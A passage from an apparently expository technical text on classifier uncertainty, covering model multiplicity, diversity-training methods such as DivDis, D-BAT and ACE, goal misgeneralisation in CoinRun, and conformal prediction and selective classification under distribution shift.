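They applied the score to language models that they had fine-tuned for classification. Using an ensemble instead of checking a single model substantially reduced the number of wrong answers that nobody reviewed, but moderately increased referrals. Small ensembles typically referred fewer correct answers than the average over the full set did, but they let more wrong answers through.

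### Removing the disagreement

Conflict between models sometimes arises because one of them is biased, and existing labels may be enough to correct it. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, build on an earlier observation by Aaron Roth and colleagues. If two models disagree substantially about a group of inputs, at least one must fit that group poorly. The main procedure works as follows:

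1. Find the two models that disagree most on a set of labelled validation examples.
2. Collect the examples on which one model's probability exceeds the other's by more than a set amount, choosing whichever direction gives the larger group.
3. Identify the model that fits the labels in this group less well.
4. Shift its probabilities towards the labels and the average of all the models, and keep the shift if the fit improves enough.
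5. Apply the same shift to new inputs on which these two models disagree in the same direction.

Suppose one model gives an average probability of 0.7 in the group and the other gives 0.4. If 45% of the labels are positive and the average over all the models is 0.5, the first model fits worse. If the procedure gives equal weight to the labels and the average over all the models, it lowers the first model's probabilities by 0.225, to an average of 0.475.

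Haghighat and colleagues applied this procedure to 25 models on each of four datasets about people's income, reoffending, moves and travel times. Two models counted as disagreeing when their probabilities differed by more than 0.05. The procedure reduced the rate of disagreement by between 91% and 99.8% and changed accuracy by between −0.7% and +2.6%. However, a measure of how far the predictions differed from the labels of similar validation examples improved by only 1% to 5%. The procedure did not correct biases that all the models shared, because those biases caused no disagreement.

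The last step could be harmful in a system meant to flag open cases. Suppose the validation set contains no cloudy tanks, but a "tank" model gives higher probabilities than a "sun" model for some other pictures. The procedure calculates a shift from those pictures and applies it to cloudy tanks too, because the models disagree about them in the same direction. The disagreement then shrinks even though nobody has labelled a cloudy tank. A developer who reconciles models this way should first record the models' original disagreement.

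Even routine adjustments can change which cases look ambiguous. Developers often *calibrate* a classifier after training, so that about 70% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.7 turn out to be positive. In *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?*, Cavus (2026) tested three calibration methods on nine credit-risk datasets, adjusting each model separately. When the models were badly calibrated at first, calibration brought their predictions closer together. When they were already well calibrated, it could increase both the calibration error and the disagreement between models, especially if the method was flexible and had few examples to learn from. A tiny shift is enough to move an applicant with a probability of 0.49 across a threshold of 0.5. Cavus warns that someone could exploit this by choosing the calibration method that gives a particular applicant the desired result,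 with little effect on the model's overall performance.

### How the choice of models affects the flags

Whether there is reason to prefer one model over another depends partly on how large a performance gap the comparison allows. Cavus measures how often a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and includes every model whose result is within 5% of the best. On one credit-card dataset, the best model ranks 99.5% of pairs correctly, so a model that ranks only 94.5% correctly would also qualify. The best model would be preferable because the other would make about ten times as many ranking errors. Every model trained on this dataset was within the 5% tolerance. Apicella and colleagues used stricter tolerances of between 0.1 and 3 percentage points of accuracy.

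The number of models compared also matters. Apicella and colleagues used smaller pools to estimate the share of models that fell within the tolerance. Estimates from ten models typically differed from the full pool of 100 by 14 percentage points, and estimates from 50 models differed by about 3. These figures do not directly measure the error in ambiguity, but they are a reason to be cautious about conclusions drawn from only five or ten models.

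Singh and colleagues point out that their scores also depend on the type of model, so the cases flagged as ambiguous in a dataset may differ between decision trees and neural networks. A flag reflects the particular set of models compared, and it can be a false alarm if that set includes a model that anyone would reject on closer inspection.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that equally accurate models disagree. An applicant who learns that an equally accurate model would have approved the loan has grounds to challenge the refusal, even if better data would have shown that the refusal was right. The bank needs to know whether its decision depended on an arbitrary choice of model, and comparing models shows this directly.

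Agreement between the models is weaker evidence than disagreement, because models retrained with new random seeds may all learn the same shortcut. A hundred networks trained on the photographs of men with glasses and women without them might well all misclassify a man without glasses. Some researchers therefore train models to disagree.

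## Training models to find rival explanations of the same data

Retrained networks often learn the same shortcut because it is much easier to learn than the other rules that fit the data. This tendency to learn the easiest rule is called *simplicity bias*. It affects networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of repeatedly adjusting a network's parameters to reduce its error. Once a network can predict the labels from an easy feature, little error remains, so it may never learn a harder feature that predicts them equally well.

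Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) show in *Agree to Disagree* how strong the bias can be. They joined handwritten digits to photographs so that, in training, a 0 always came with a car and a 1 with a truck. In the test pictures, the vehicle determined the label and the digit was random. An ordinary network scored 50.0%, which is chance level, so it had evidently learned only the digit. In another experiment, each of the ten digits had its own colour during training. When the colours were made random, the network scored 12.3%, compared with 10% for guessing.

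Pagliardini and colleagues look for a few of the simplest rules that fit the training data, hoping that the correct one is among them. They keep the preference for simple rules because it usually helps on new data.

Training more networks in the ordinary way may not find these rules. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, used Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds whatever the background. In their strictest version, every labelled waterbird appears against water and every labelled landbird against land. They trained two networks independently and used a few extra labels to pick the better one. On the hardest of the four combinations of bird and background, the chosen network was right only 36% of the time, compared with 82% for a pair of classifiers trained to differ.

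### Heads that fit the same labels but answer independently

Lee and colleagues illustrate their method, DivDis, with labelled photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand. A classifier could fit these labels by recognising either the animal or the background. DivDis also needs unlabelled photographs from the setting where the classifier will be used, including some that break the pattern, such as cows on sand.

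The network has a shared part, which turns a picture into a list of features, and several *heads*, small classifiers that each predict a label from those features. Training minimises

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p)

Here L(fᵢ) is the error of head i on the labelled pictures, so every head has to fit the labels. I(fᵢ; fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled pictures, which measures how much knowing one head's prediction helps predict the other's. KL(pᵢ ‖ p) measures how far the proportions of labels that head i predicts on the unlabelled pictures differ from the expected proportions, such as those in the labelled data. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on the mutual information and KL terms.

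A simpler loss would just reward disagreement. But a head that reversed every answer of another head would disagree with it completely and still rely on the same feature. Suppose one head of a tank detector has learned "sun", and the unlabelled batch contains equal numbers of sunny tanks, cloudy tanks, sunny forests and cloudy forests:

| The other head's answers on the batch | Share of pictures on which the heads disagree | Mutual information |
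|---|---|---|
| Positive if the picture shows sun | 0% | 1 bit |
| Positive if the picture shows no sun | 100% | 1 bit |
| Positive if the picture shows a tank | 50% | 0 |
| Always negative | 50% | 0 |

Minimising mutual information therefore discourages both copying and reversal, and favours a head that uses a different feature. It does not discourage a head from giving every unlabelled picture the same label, so the loss also includes the KL term.

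After training, a person labels the few unlabelled pictures on which the heads differ most, measured by the sum of |fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| over all pairs of heads. The developer keeps the head that gets the most right. In a task that combined digits with cars and trucks, a single label was enough. A person can sometimes choose a head without new labels by looking at a map of the pixels that each head relies on. On one training picture, the maps showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle.

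On the original Waterbirds task, where some labelled birds appear on the "wrong" background, DivDis classified 81.0% of the hardest group correctly, against 62.5% for JTT, the best earlier method in the comparison. The researchers chose the settings for both methods by average accuracy, which does not require anyone to label the backgrounds. When they chose the settings by accuracy on the hardest group, JTT reached 86.7% and DivDis 85.6%. On celebrity photographs, DivDis scored 55.0% and JTT 40.6% when average accuracy determined the settings. When accuracy on the hardest group determined them, DivDis still scored 55.0%, but JTT scored 81.1%. In these tests, DivDis therefore had an advantage only when the settings were chosen without knowing which feature was misleading.

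Lee and colleagues also compared methods on data where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly. DivDis did better with 4 labels from the conditions of use than two other methods did with 128. It uses these labels only to choose between classifiers it has already trained, whereas the other methods have to learn the right feature from them. The comparison favours DivDis somewhat, because it also trained on unlabelled pictures, which the others did not use. In a fairer test, every method could use unlabelled images. The task was to detect tumours in images from a hospital absent from the labelled data. DivDis scored 90.4%, and the next best method scored 86.7%.

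### Training a second model to contradict the first

Pagliardini and colleagues developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains the first model in the ordinary way, then trains a separate second model to fit the labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. For two labels, the second model's loss is its error on the labelled data plus a weight α times the sum, over the unlabelled inputs, of

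A(x) = −log(p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0))

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first model gives to label 0, and so on. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities. If the first model gives "tank" a probability of 0.1 and the second gives it 0.1 too, the penalty is 1.71, using natural logarithms. If the second gives it 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.20.

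This loss trains the second model to disagree with the first as much as possible while still fitting the training data. The correct rule also fits that data, so it should disagree with the first model no more than the second model does. The disagreement between the two models therefore gives a rough upper limit on how wrong the first could be.

Pagliardini and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which two features, such as colour and shape, predict the training labels equally well. They prove that if the first model uses only colour and the unlabelled data contain the combinations missing from training, the second model uses only shape. In the tank example, suppose the first model has learned "sun" and the unlabelled pictures are all cloudy tanks and sunny forests. Of the four rules that fit the labels, only "tank" contradicts "sun" on every one of these pictures.

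With D-BAT, accuracy on the cars and trucks rose from 50.0% to 73.3%, but only to 58.0% when the unlabelled pictures showed other things, such as frogs and cats. In a task with coats and dresses instead of vehicles, accuracy was 52.9% with ordinary training and 94.8% with D-BAT, or 89.0% when the unlabelled pictures showed other things.

The method can also make an ensemble less confident about unfamiliar inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles on five kinds of object, gave D-BAT unlabelled pictures of five others, and tested all the ensembles on a different collection of pictures. Ordinary deep ensembles and dropout made many predictions with probabilities above 0.9, while most of D-BAT's were below 0.7. D-BAT's accuracy on the original five kinds was within a percentage point of the deep ensemble's.

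Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail if the unlabelled data is poorly chosen. For example, if the unlabelled pictures came from a different camera, the second model could learn to recognise that camera and reverse the first model's answers on those pictures. The two models would then disagree without having learned different concepts.

Both methods train models to disagree only on unlabelled data. This makes sense because, according to *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, ensembles trained to make diverse predictions on the training data itself have to trade accuracy for diversity.

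### Faces, captions and coins

Stuart Armstrong and his colleagues at the company Aligned AI reached the same idea through work on AI alignment. They use the term *concept extrapolation* for the general task of safely extending a concept or goal to situations where the features that used to define it no longer occur together. In their HappyFaces benchmark, the labelled photographs show smiling people with the word "HAPPY" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "SAD". In the unlabelled photographs, the face and the word sometimes conflict. The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word, without labels for any conflicting photograph.

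The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled inputs on which the rival concepts conflict. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* scores an algorithm by its average performance at mix rates from 0% to 30%, and notes that an algorithm can get 75% right by behaving mostly at random. For example, if the caption and expression conflict in half the test pictures, two copies of a caption classifier would get every caption and half the expressions right, an average of 75%.

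The low mix rates are deliberately difficult, because DivDis works best at about 50%. In the earlier tank example, the rules "tank" and "sun" conflict on only 10% of the pictures in use, so their mutual information is 0.53 bits rather than zero. The loss therefore pushes the heads to disagree more often than the two real concepts do.

In his interview on AXRP, Armstrong describes an even simpler case, in which each picture shows two zeros or two ones, one above the other. People see two features, the upper digit and the lower one, but a classifier could equally well use the left curve of the upper zero or any of hundreds of other fragments. The unlabelled data determine which of these ambiguities matter. If the unlabelled pictures often combine a zero with a one, the useful distinction is between the upper and lower digits, but if they combine half of one digit with half of another, a different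 distinction is useful. This partly answers Soares's worry about a system that asks endless questions about the wind, because the system has no reason to ask about a feature that always appears together with the others in use.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to an agent playing a simple video game, also called CoinRun. The agent earns a reward by reaching a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" earn the same rewards. The test puts the coin in a random place. An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal in such a test shows *goal misgeneralisation*.

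Their algorithm, ACE, let the agent explore 50 of the new levels for 50 time steps each, without any reward information. It compared what the agent saw with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A "prudent" agent then maximised the average of the two. For another agent, a person looked at one typical high-scoring image from each candidate and chose the one with the coin. With this single bit of feedback, the agent trained for a further 100,000 time steps on the chosen reward function.

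| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves and jumps to the right at random | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one bit of human feedback | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did only 3.63 percentage points better than one that simply headed right, and Armstrong and colleagues saw it jump against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it. The ACE agent went back for the coin in the same situation, and it beat the agent that simply headed right by 16.20 points. This is good evidence that the ACE agent had learned to pursue the coin, but the paper's claim to have solved the problem is too strong, since the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues do not report how an agent trained on randomly placed coins would do, so it is unclear how many of those failures come from pursuing the wrong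 goal and how many from a lack of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced the test, reports that more varied training can also help, although a developer then has to know what to vary.

The bigger problem in 2023 was that ACE was proprietary. The paper describes the inputs and the results but gives no loss function, so other researchers could not rerun the experiment, test ACE on other games or identify which part of the procedure produced the gain. One favourable result from the company that owns the algorithm is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that ACE could scale to a full solution of goal misgeneralisation.

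### How much depends on the unlabelled data and the network

DivDis and D-BAT had public code, and Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, used it to test when the two methods work. They began with a task simple enough for a proof. The inputs are points in a square, and the possible rules are straight lines through its centre, each with one side positive. The correct rule labels the right half positive, and a misleading rule labels the lower half positive. All the training points lie in the upper left and lower right quarters, where the two rules agree. The first model learns the misleading rule, and each method then looks for a second one. (To compare only the losses, Benoit and colleagues trained the models one after the other for both methods.)

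| Mix rate of the unlabelled points | Second rule with D-BAT | Second rule with DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | The correct rule | A diagonal rule that is right on 75% of the square |
| 50% | The reverse of the misleading rule, right on 50% of the square | The correct rule |

D-BAT's loss is lowest when the models disagree on every unlabelled point, and DivDis's loss is lowest when they disagree on half of them, so each method recovers the correct rule only if the unlabelled data happen to have the mix rate that suits it. At rates in between, the second rule falls between the two in its column. The reverse of the misleading rule also contradicts every training label, so in this part of the theorem the pressure to disagree has overridden the labels, which a developer would at least notice.

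Benoit and colleagues found the same pattern with pictures that combined digits with cars and trucks. D-BAT did best at a mix rate of 100% and DivDis at 50%, and accuracy was up to 30 percentage points lower at other rates. Changing the weight on disagreement or the number of models did not restore the lost accuracy.

They also prove that diversity alone guarantees very little. For n unlabelled inputs with two possible labels, there can be 2n − 1 models such that every pair disagrees on at least half the inputs and no model gets more than half of them right. The tank detector is an example with n = 2. The unseen inputs are a cloudy tank and a sunny forest, and the three wrong rules are "sun", "tank and sun" and "tank or sun". All three fit the training labels, and each pair disagrees on at least one of the two inputs. But "sun" gets both wrong, and each of the others gets one wrong. Finding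 "tank" therefore requires something besides diversity, such as the network's bias toward certain rules.

Those preferences depend on the network's architecture and on its *pretraining*, the general training it receives before the task. Benoit and colleagues tried a range of pretrained networks on the strict version of Waterbirds and on pictures of household and office objects. The second-best network was 10 to 20 points less accurate than the best, and no network was best on both datasets. The network that did best on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, did much worse than the best network on each dataset, so a developer could not have used ImageNet scores to choose.

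Adding hypotheses did not improve results on Waterbirds, although Lee and colleagues had shown that 20 heads could cover all the straight-line rules consistent with a two-dimensional task. D-BAT with the second-best network scored 57.1% whether it had two, three, four or five hypotheses. DivDis stayed between 48% and 52%, and its performance fell with 64 heads. These scores assume that someone always picks the best hypothesis, so they were low because the search had not found a better one.

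The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues constructed two unlabelled sets for the same labelled photographs. With one, D-BAT scored 89.2% using a simple fully connected network and 56.7% using ResNet18, a common image network. With the other, it scored 55.4% using the simple network and 77.0% using ResNet18. They designed the sets to produce this reversal, so the results do not show how often such reversals occur.

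### Disagreeing only where the models already differ

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, published a loss function for ACE, with a note that a patent is pending. It addresses the sensitivity to the mix rate. The developer sets a lower bound on the mix rate, and training with two heads then works as follows:

1. For each unlabelled input, calculate the probability that head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1, and the probability of the reverse.
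2. Select the inputs with the highest probability of each kind of disagreement, up to the number that the lower bound implies.
3. Train the heads to be more confident in those disagreements, while both continue to fit the labelled data.
4. Repeat with the updated heads, raising the bound gradually from zero to its chosen value.

With 1,000 unlabelled pictures and a bound of 10%, the loss trains the heads to disagree on 100 pictures, 50 in each direction. It does not reward or penalise disagreement on the other 900, so the heads can agree about familiar pictures. Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of concepts achieves the lowest possible loss whenever the bound is no higher than the true mix rate. The correct pair achieves the lowest DivDis loss only if the concepts are independent on the unlabelled data, and the lowest D-BAT loss only if they always conflict.

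Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six image and text datasets at mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE with a bound of 10% did best when the true rate was 10%, but its accuracy fell as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above and poorly at lower rates. The 2025 method therefore widens the range of conditions in which the search succeeds, but a developer still has to choose a suitable bound. They propose inferring the bound from the loss on held-out data, which needs no new labels. Several of them work or have worked with the company behind ACE, but other researchers can now check the results for classifiers. The paper does not cover agents, so it adds no evidence about the CoinRun result.

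Defenders of these methods can also answer some of the other criticisms. The theorem shows that a set of 2n − 1 useless models exists, not that training would find it. Benoit and colleagues themselves measured the models that DivDis and D-BAT produced and found that they still reflected the network's usual biases, which often favour sensible rules. The gap between the best and second-best networks also does not show that ordinary training would have done better with either.

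Models that disagree in the right places may be enough to flag difficult inputs even if none of them is correct, but the two-dimensional task shows that this works only partly. When DivDis learns the diagonal rule, that rule agrees with the misleading rule on half of the conflicting points, where both are wrong, so the system would flag only the other half. When D-BAT learns the reverse of the misleading rule, the models disagree everywhere, so the system would flag every input. Selective disagreement looks more promising for flagging because it does not push the models to disagree on familiar inputs, though Daniels and colleagues mainly measure whether the heads match human concepts.

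Training models to disagree on supplied samples also takes a lot of computation, according to Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*. More disagreement among the models does not always help, either. *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision* (2026) studies labels on which annotators differ, and reports that whether to train an ensemble's members to disagree more or less depends on the structure of the annotators' disagreement.

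All the versions tested here also need unlabelled data that includes examples where the concepts indicate different labels. As the mix rate approaches zero, DivDis and D-BAT fall to chance, which Benoit and colleagues consider unavoidable because nothing in the data then separates the two rules. If every unlabelled photograph from the field showed a sunny tank or a cloudy forest, nothing would push a tank detector's heads to differ, and the detector might fail to flag the first cloudy tank.

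## Bounding how often the classifier errs

The methods so far all search for rules that fit the data but disagree with each other, and they can all miss the rule that matters. Some statisticians instead test a finished classifier on labelled examples it has not seen and use the results to bound how often it will be wrong on new ones. The bound requires no list of hypotheses, no prior and no assumption that the correct rule is in the class. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk, Alex Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book, obtains such a bound by outputting a set of labels instead of a single one.

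### Ranking the held-out examples

In the most common version, *split conformal prediction*, the developer keeps some labelled examples out of training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, give these steps:

1. Choose a score that is high when a label fits an input badly. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives to the label.
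2. Calculate the score of each of the n held-out examples with its true label.
3. Choose an error level α. The threshold q is the k-th smallest of these scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most q.

With 99 held-out pictures and an error level of 5%, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.8, the detector outputs the set of all labels to which it gives a probability of at least 0.2. The *coverage*, the share of cases in which the set contains the true label, is at least 95%.

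The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, meaning that the held-out examples and the new one are equally likely to arrive in any order. Independent draws from one source satisfy this. The classifier has trained on none of the 100 pictures, so the new picture's score with its true label is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100, if there are no ties. The set omits the true label only if that score exceeds the 95th smallest of the other 99, which puts it between 96th and 100th and has a 5 in 100 chance of happening.

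The guarantee holds even for a terrible classifier, because the argument doesn't depend on how the classifier works. But a terrible classifier produces uninformative sets. If the scores were random noise, each label would be included in the set 95% of the time, and about 90% of pictures would receive both labels. The 95% is an average over possible choices of the held-out pictures. With 99 held-out pictures, the coverage for a particular choice has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points.

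A set with one label can serve as the classifier's answer. A set with two labels means that the classifier could not exclude either, and an empty set means that neither label fits as well as true labels usually do. Both results are reasons to ask a person. With only two possible labels and the simple score above, which of these results occurs depends on the threshold q. For example, a picture with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets both labels if q is 0.8 and neither if q is 0.1.

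However, when the classifier gives a single label, that label may be wrong more than 5% of the time. If 200 pictures out of 1,000 get both labels, those sets cannot be wrong, so all 50 permitted errors may fall on the other 800, an error rate of 6.25%. If 900 pictures get both labels, half of the 100 single labels could be wrong.

### Bounding the errors among the answers

A user who acts only on the classifier's answers needs a bound on the errors among them. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, provide one for a classifier that abstains when its confidence is below a threshold. The error rate among its answers is its *selective risk*:

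selective risk = P(it answers and is wrong) / answer rate

Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and usually lowers the selective risk too, so the user chooses a threshold by trading error against answer rate. The perfect selective classifier described earlier is at the zero-risk end of this trade-off, but only if its hypothesis class contains the correct hypothesis.

Geifman and El-Yaniv take a trained network, use its highest label probability as its confidence, and search for a suitable threshold on a fresh labelled sample. Suppose the network would answer m of these examples at some threshold and get e of them wrong. The upper bound on its true error rate is the value b for which so few errors would be very unlikely:

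Σ (from j = 0 to e) C(m, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ′

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j examples from m, and δ′ is the permitted chance that the bound fails. The search halves the range of thresholds at each step, so 5,000 examples require 13 steps, and each step gets a thirteenth of the total permitted chance of failure.

With that total set at 0.1%, the networks could answer these shares of new pictures:

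| Error allowed among the answers | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 84.7% | 21.3% | 25.9% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 44.5% | 48.8% |

The measured error stayed below the bound every time. On CIFAR-10, the network got about 6.5% of pictures wrong when it answered all of them, so abstaining on 15% cut its error rate by more than two thirds. Better networks would answer more often. The error rate also depends on how confidence is measured. When an ImageNet network answered 60% of the pictures, its error rate was 10% if it ranked them by its highest probability and over 20% if it ranked them using dropout.

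### How an average can hide a group

Both guarantees hold only on average. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of all patients but wrong for everyone under 25, if they are right for more than 95% of older patients.

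Patients would prefer *conditional coverage*, a 95% guarantee for each possible input. Earlier proofs showed that if inputs vary continuously and nothing is assumed about the data, any method that guarantees conditional coverage must output intervals of infinite expected length. This is because the method cannot rule out an abrupt change in the outcome at exactly the new patient's values.

Barber and colleagues therefore set a weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude solution is to lower the overall error level to 0.5%. Even if every error fell in one such group, its error rate would be at most 5%. This makes the intervals much wider, but Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better for all such groups at once.

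Naming the groups in advance makes the problem manageable. The developer calculates a separate threshold for each group from that group's held-out examples. When an input belongs to several groups, Barber and colleagues use the largest of their thresholds. This works well if the VC dimension of the collection of groups, a measure of its complexity, is small compared with the number of held-out examples. At an error level of 5%, each group needs at least 19 held-out examples. With fewer, k is larger than n and the set has to contain every label, which is a sensible default for an untested group.

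Abstention does not reliably protect a neglected group either. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested abstention on five datasets where a misleading feature usually predicted the label. Average accuracy rose on all five as the networks answered less often. But when the task was to identify hair colour in celebrity photographs, with gender as the misleading feature, accuracy fell for the group the network classified least accurately, because its errors on that group became more frequent as its confidence rose.

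On a task that compares pairs of sentences, answering half as often raised accuracy from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst. On chest X-rays, a network can learn to detect fluid around the lungs by looking for the chest tube that doctors often use to treat it. The network then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whose condition may still be undiagnosed. When Jones and colleagues trained networks to be about equally accurate on every group, abstention helped all the groups, but that training requires someone to identify the groups first.

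### The cloudy tank again

Exchangeability fails under distribution shift. For example, suppose the tank detector has learned to detect sun instead of tanks, and always gives its most probable label a probability between 0.95 and 0.99. The held-out pictures show only sunny tanks and cloudy forests, so it classifies them all correctly and every score is at most 0.05. With a threshold of 0.048, it outputs only labels with a probability of at least 0.952. For a cloudy tank, it gives "no tank" a probability of 0.97 and "tank" 0.03, so it wrongly outputs only "no tank".

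No held-out picture resembles a cloudy tank, so nothing could have raised the threshold. A separate threshold for cloudy pictures would not help, because the held-out cloudy pictures are all forests. Taylor and colleagues observe that a conformal predictor must usually output several labels for ambiguous inputs to reach its target coverage, but this is true only if ambiguous inputs are common enough among the held-out examples to affect the average.

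A small shift can lower average coverage only slightly. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) includes a theorem that coverage stays above 1 − α − ρ if no event's probability changes by more than ρ. In the earlier example, the unseen combinations make up 10% of the pictures in use, so the guarantee falls from 95% to 85%. The "sun" detector comes close to this limit, covering about 95% of the familiar pictures and none of the others, or about 85.5% overall.

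If the developer knows how the inputs have changed, weighting can restore the guarantee. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes a method that Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues published in 2019. It gives each held-out example the weight

w(x) = probability of x in use / probability of x in the held-out data

Each held-out picture is weighted by how common pictures of its kind are in use, divided by how common they are in the held-out data. If foggy pictures are twice as common in use, each held-out foggy picture counts double. The method assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, which is true in the tank example. But the held-out data contains no pictures of tanks on cloudy days, so the denominator is zero for those pictures and weighting cannot make up for their absence.

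Adaptive methods adjust the error level as labels arrive. In the version that Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, the level falls after every miss and rises slightly after every success:

new level = old level + γ · (α − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the set omitted the true label and 0 otherwise. With α at 5% and γ at 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points and a success raises it by 0.05, so the long-run share of misses settles at 5% whatever the inputs are. If an enemy sent only cloudy tanks, five would get past the "sun" detector with its 99 held-out pictures before it began to output both labels. This is an impressive guarantee for a stream of small decisions, but it requires prompt labels and works by learning from errors that have already happened.

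In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) calibrate on unlabelled inputs from the new conditions, using the classifier's predictions as labels and adding randomness where it is uncertain. On standard image datasets, this reduced the loss of coverage but made the prediction sets larger. It would not help the "sun" detector, which labels cloudy photos of tanks as forests with high confidence, because those wrong labels would be used for calibration.

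Suppose instead that the developer labels a fresh batch from the field and recalibrates. A tenth of the scores now come from wrong answers, so the 95% threshold falls in the middle of that tenth. Average coverage recovers, but about half of all pictures, including familiar ones, get both labels, and half of the cloudy tanks still get only "no tank". Recalibration cannot single out the cloudy tanks because the detector's probabilities don't distinguish them from other pictures.

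*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) makes better use of the new labels by training a second classifier, the *audit model*, to predict whether the original classifier's answer is right. If the original classifier answers "no tank" and the audit model estimates a 30% chance that this is right, "tank" receives a probability of 70%. The usual conformal procedure then runs on these corrected probabilities, using labelled examples that were not used to train the audit model.

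In one test, a classifier trained to detect tumours in images from one hospital received a mixture in which 10% of the images came from another hospital. Standard conformal prediction kept its 90% coverage overall, but its coverage was well below 90% on the images where the classifier was unreliable. The audited versions improved coverage on those images with sets of similar size. Retraining the classifier on the same new labels produced larger sets that did not distinguish reliable cases from unreliable ones.

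This is the most useful recent repair for the problem of ambiguous inputs, because it directs the flags to where the classifier fails. It still depends on a good audit model. Zhou and colleagues prove a guarantee for unreliable inputs as a group, but if these make up 10% of all inputs and the audit model puts 1% of all inputs in the wrong group, the guarantee drops from 90% to 79%. An audit model that had never seen a labelled cloudy tank could also miss the problem entirely.

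### When one error is too many

Taylor and colleagues make the more basic objection that a 95% guarantee is not good enough when a single error could be a disaster. A developer can choose a lower error level, but the amount of data required soon becomes impractical. At a level of one in a million, split conformal prediction needs 999,999 held-out examples before it can output anything except the full set of labels. With Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound, showing with 99.9% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million requires the classifier to answer about 6.9 million examples without a mistake. The examples must also come from the same source as the inputs in use, and a disaster is likely to involve an input from elsewhere.

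Bounding the average error can be defended on the grounds that zero-error protocols rest on a worse assumption, that the class of models contains the correct rule. Nobody can verify this for a class of neural networks, whereas a developer can at least look for a shift in the data by labelling a fresh sample. A bound on the average error may be what the user needs for a spam filter, or for a first reading of medical scans with a doctor as backup, but it is unsuited to finding a single unprecedented case that matters.

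### Separating ignorance from noise

A prediction set with two labels also does not show why the classifier is unsure. *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification* (2026) argues that set size should mainly reflect noise, because the scores come from one network's probabilities. Even so, set size does not track noise closely. The paper cites a 2025 study by Hagos and Lundström that found at most a weak correlation between set size and human annotations of ambiguous inputs.

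Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?*, find a better signal in *full conformal prediction*, an older version that refits the model with the new input added under each possible label in turn. If the training data settle the answer, adding one example with a wrong label hardly changes the model, but if they leave it open, the model easily fits either label. Zargarbashi and colleagues call the rise in the label's probability after refitting *formability*, Φ.

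For a Bayesian learner, the connection with disagreement is exact. Let p be the probability that a rule gives to the label, and let w be the average of p over the posterior. Adding the example multiplies each rule's weight by p, so the new average is E[p²]/w, and

Φ = E[p²]/w − w = Var(p)/w

The variance of the rules' predictions is therefore w · Φ. If two equally weighted models give "tank" 0.9 and 0.1, adding the label "tank" raises the average from 0.5 to 0.82. Formability is this increase, 0.32, and the variance is 0.5 · 0.32 = 0.16. If both models give 0.5, as for the blurred photograph, formability and variance are both zero.

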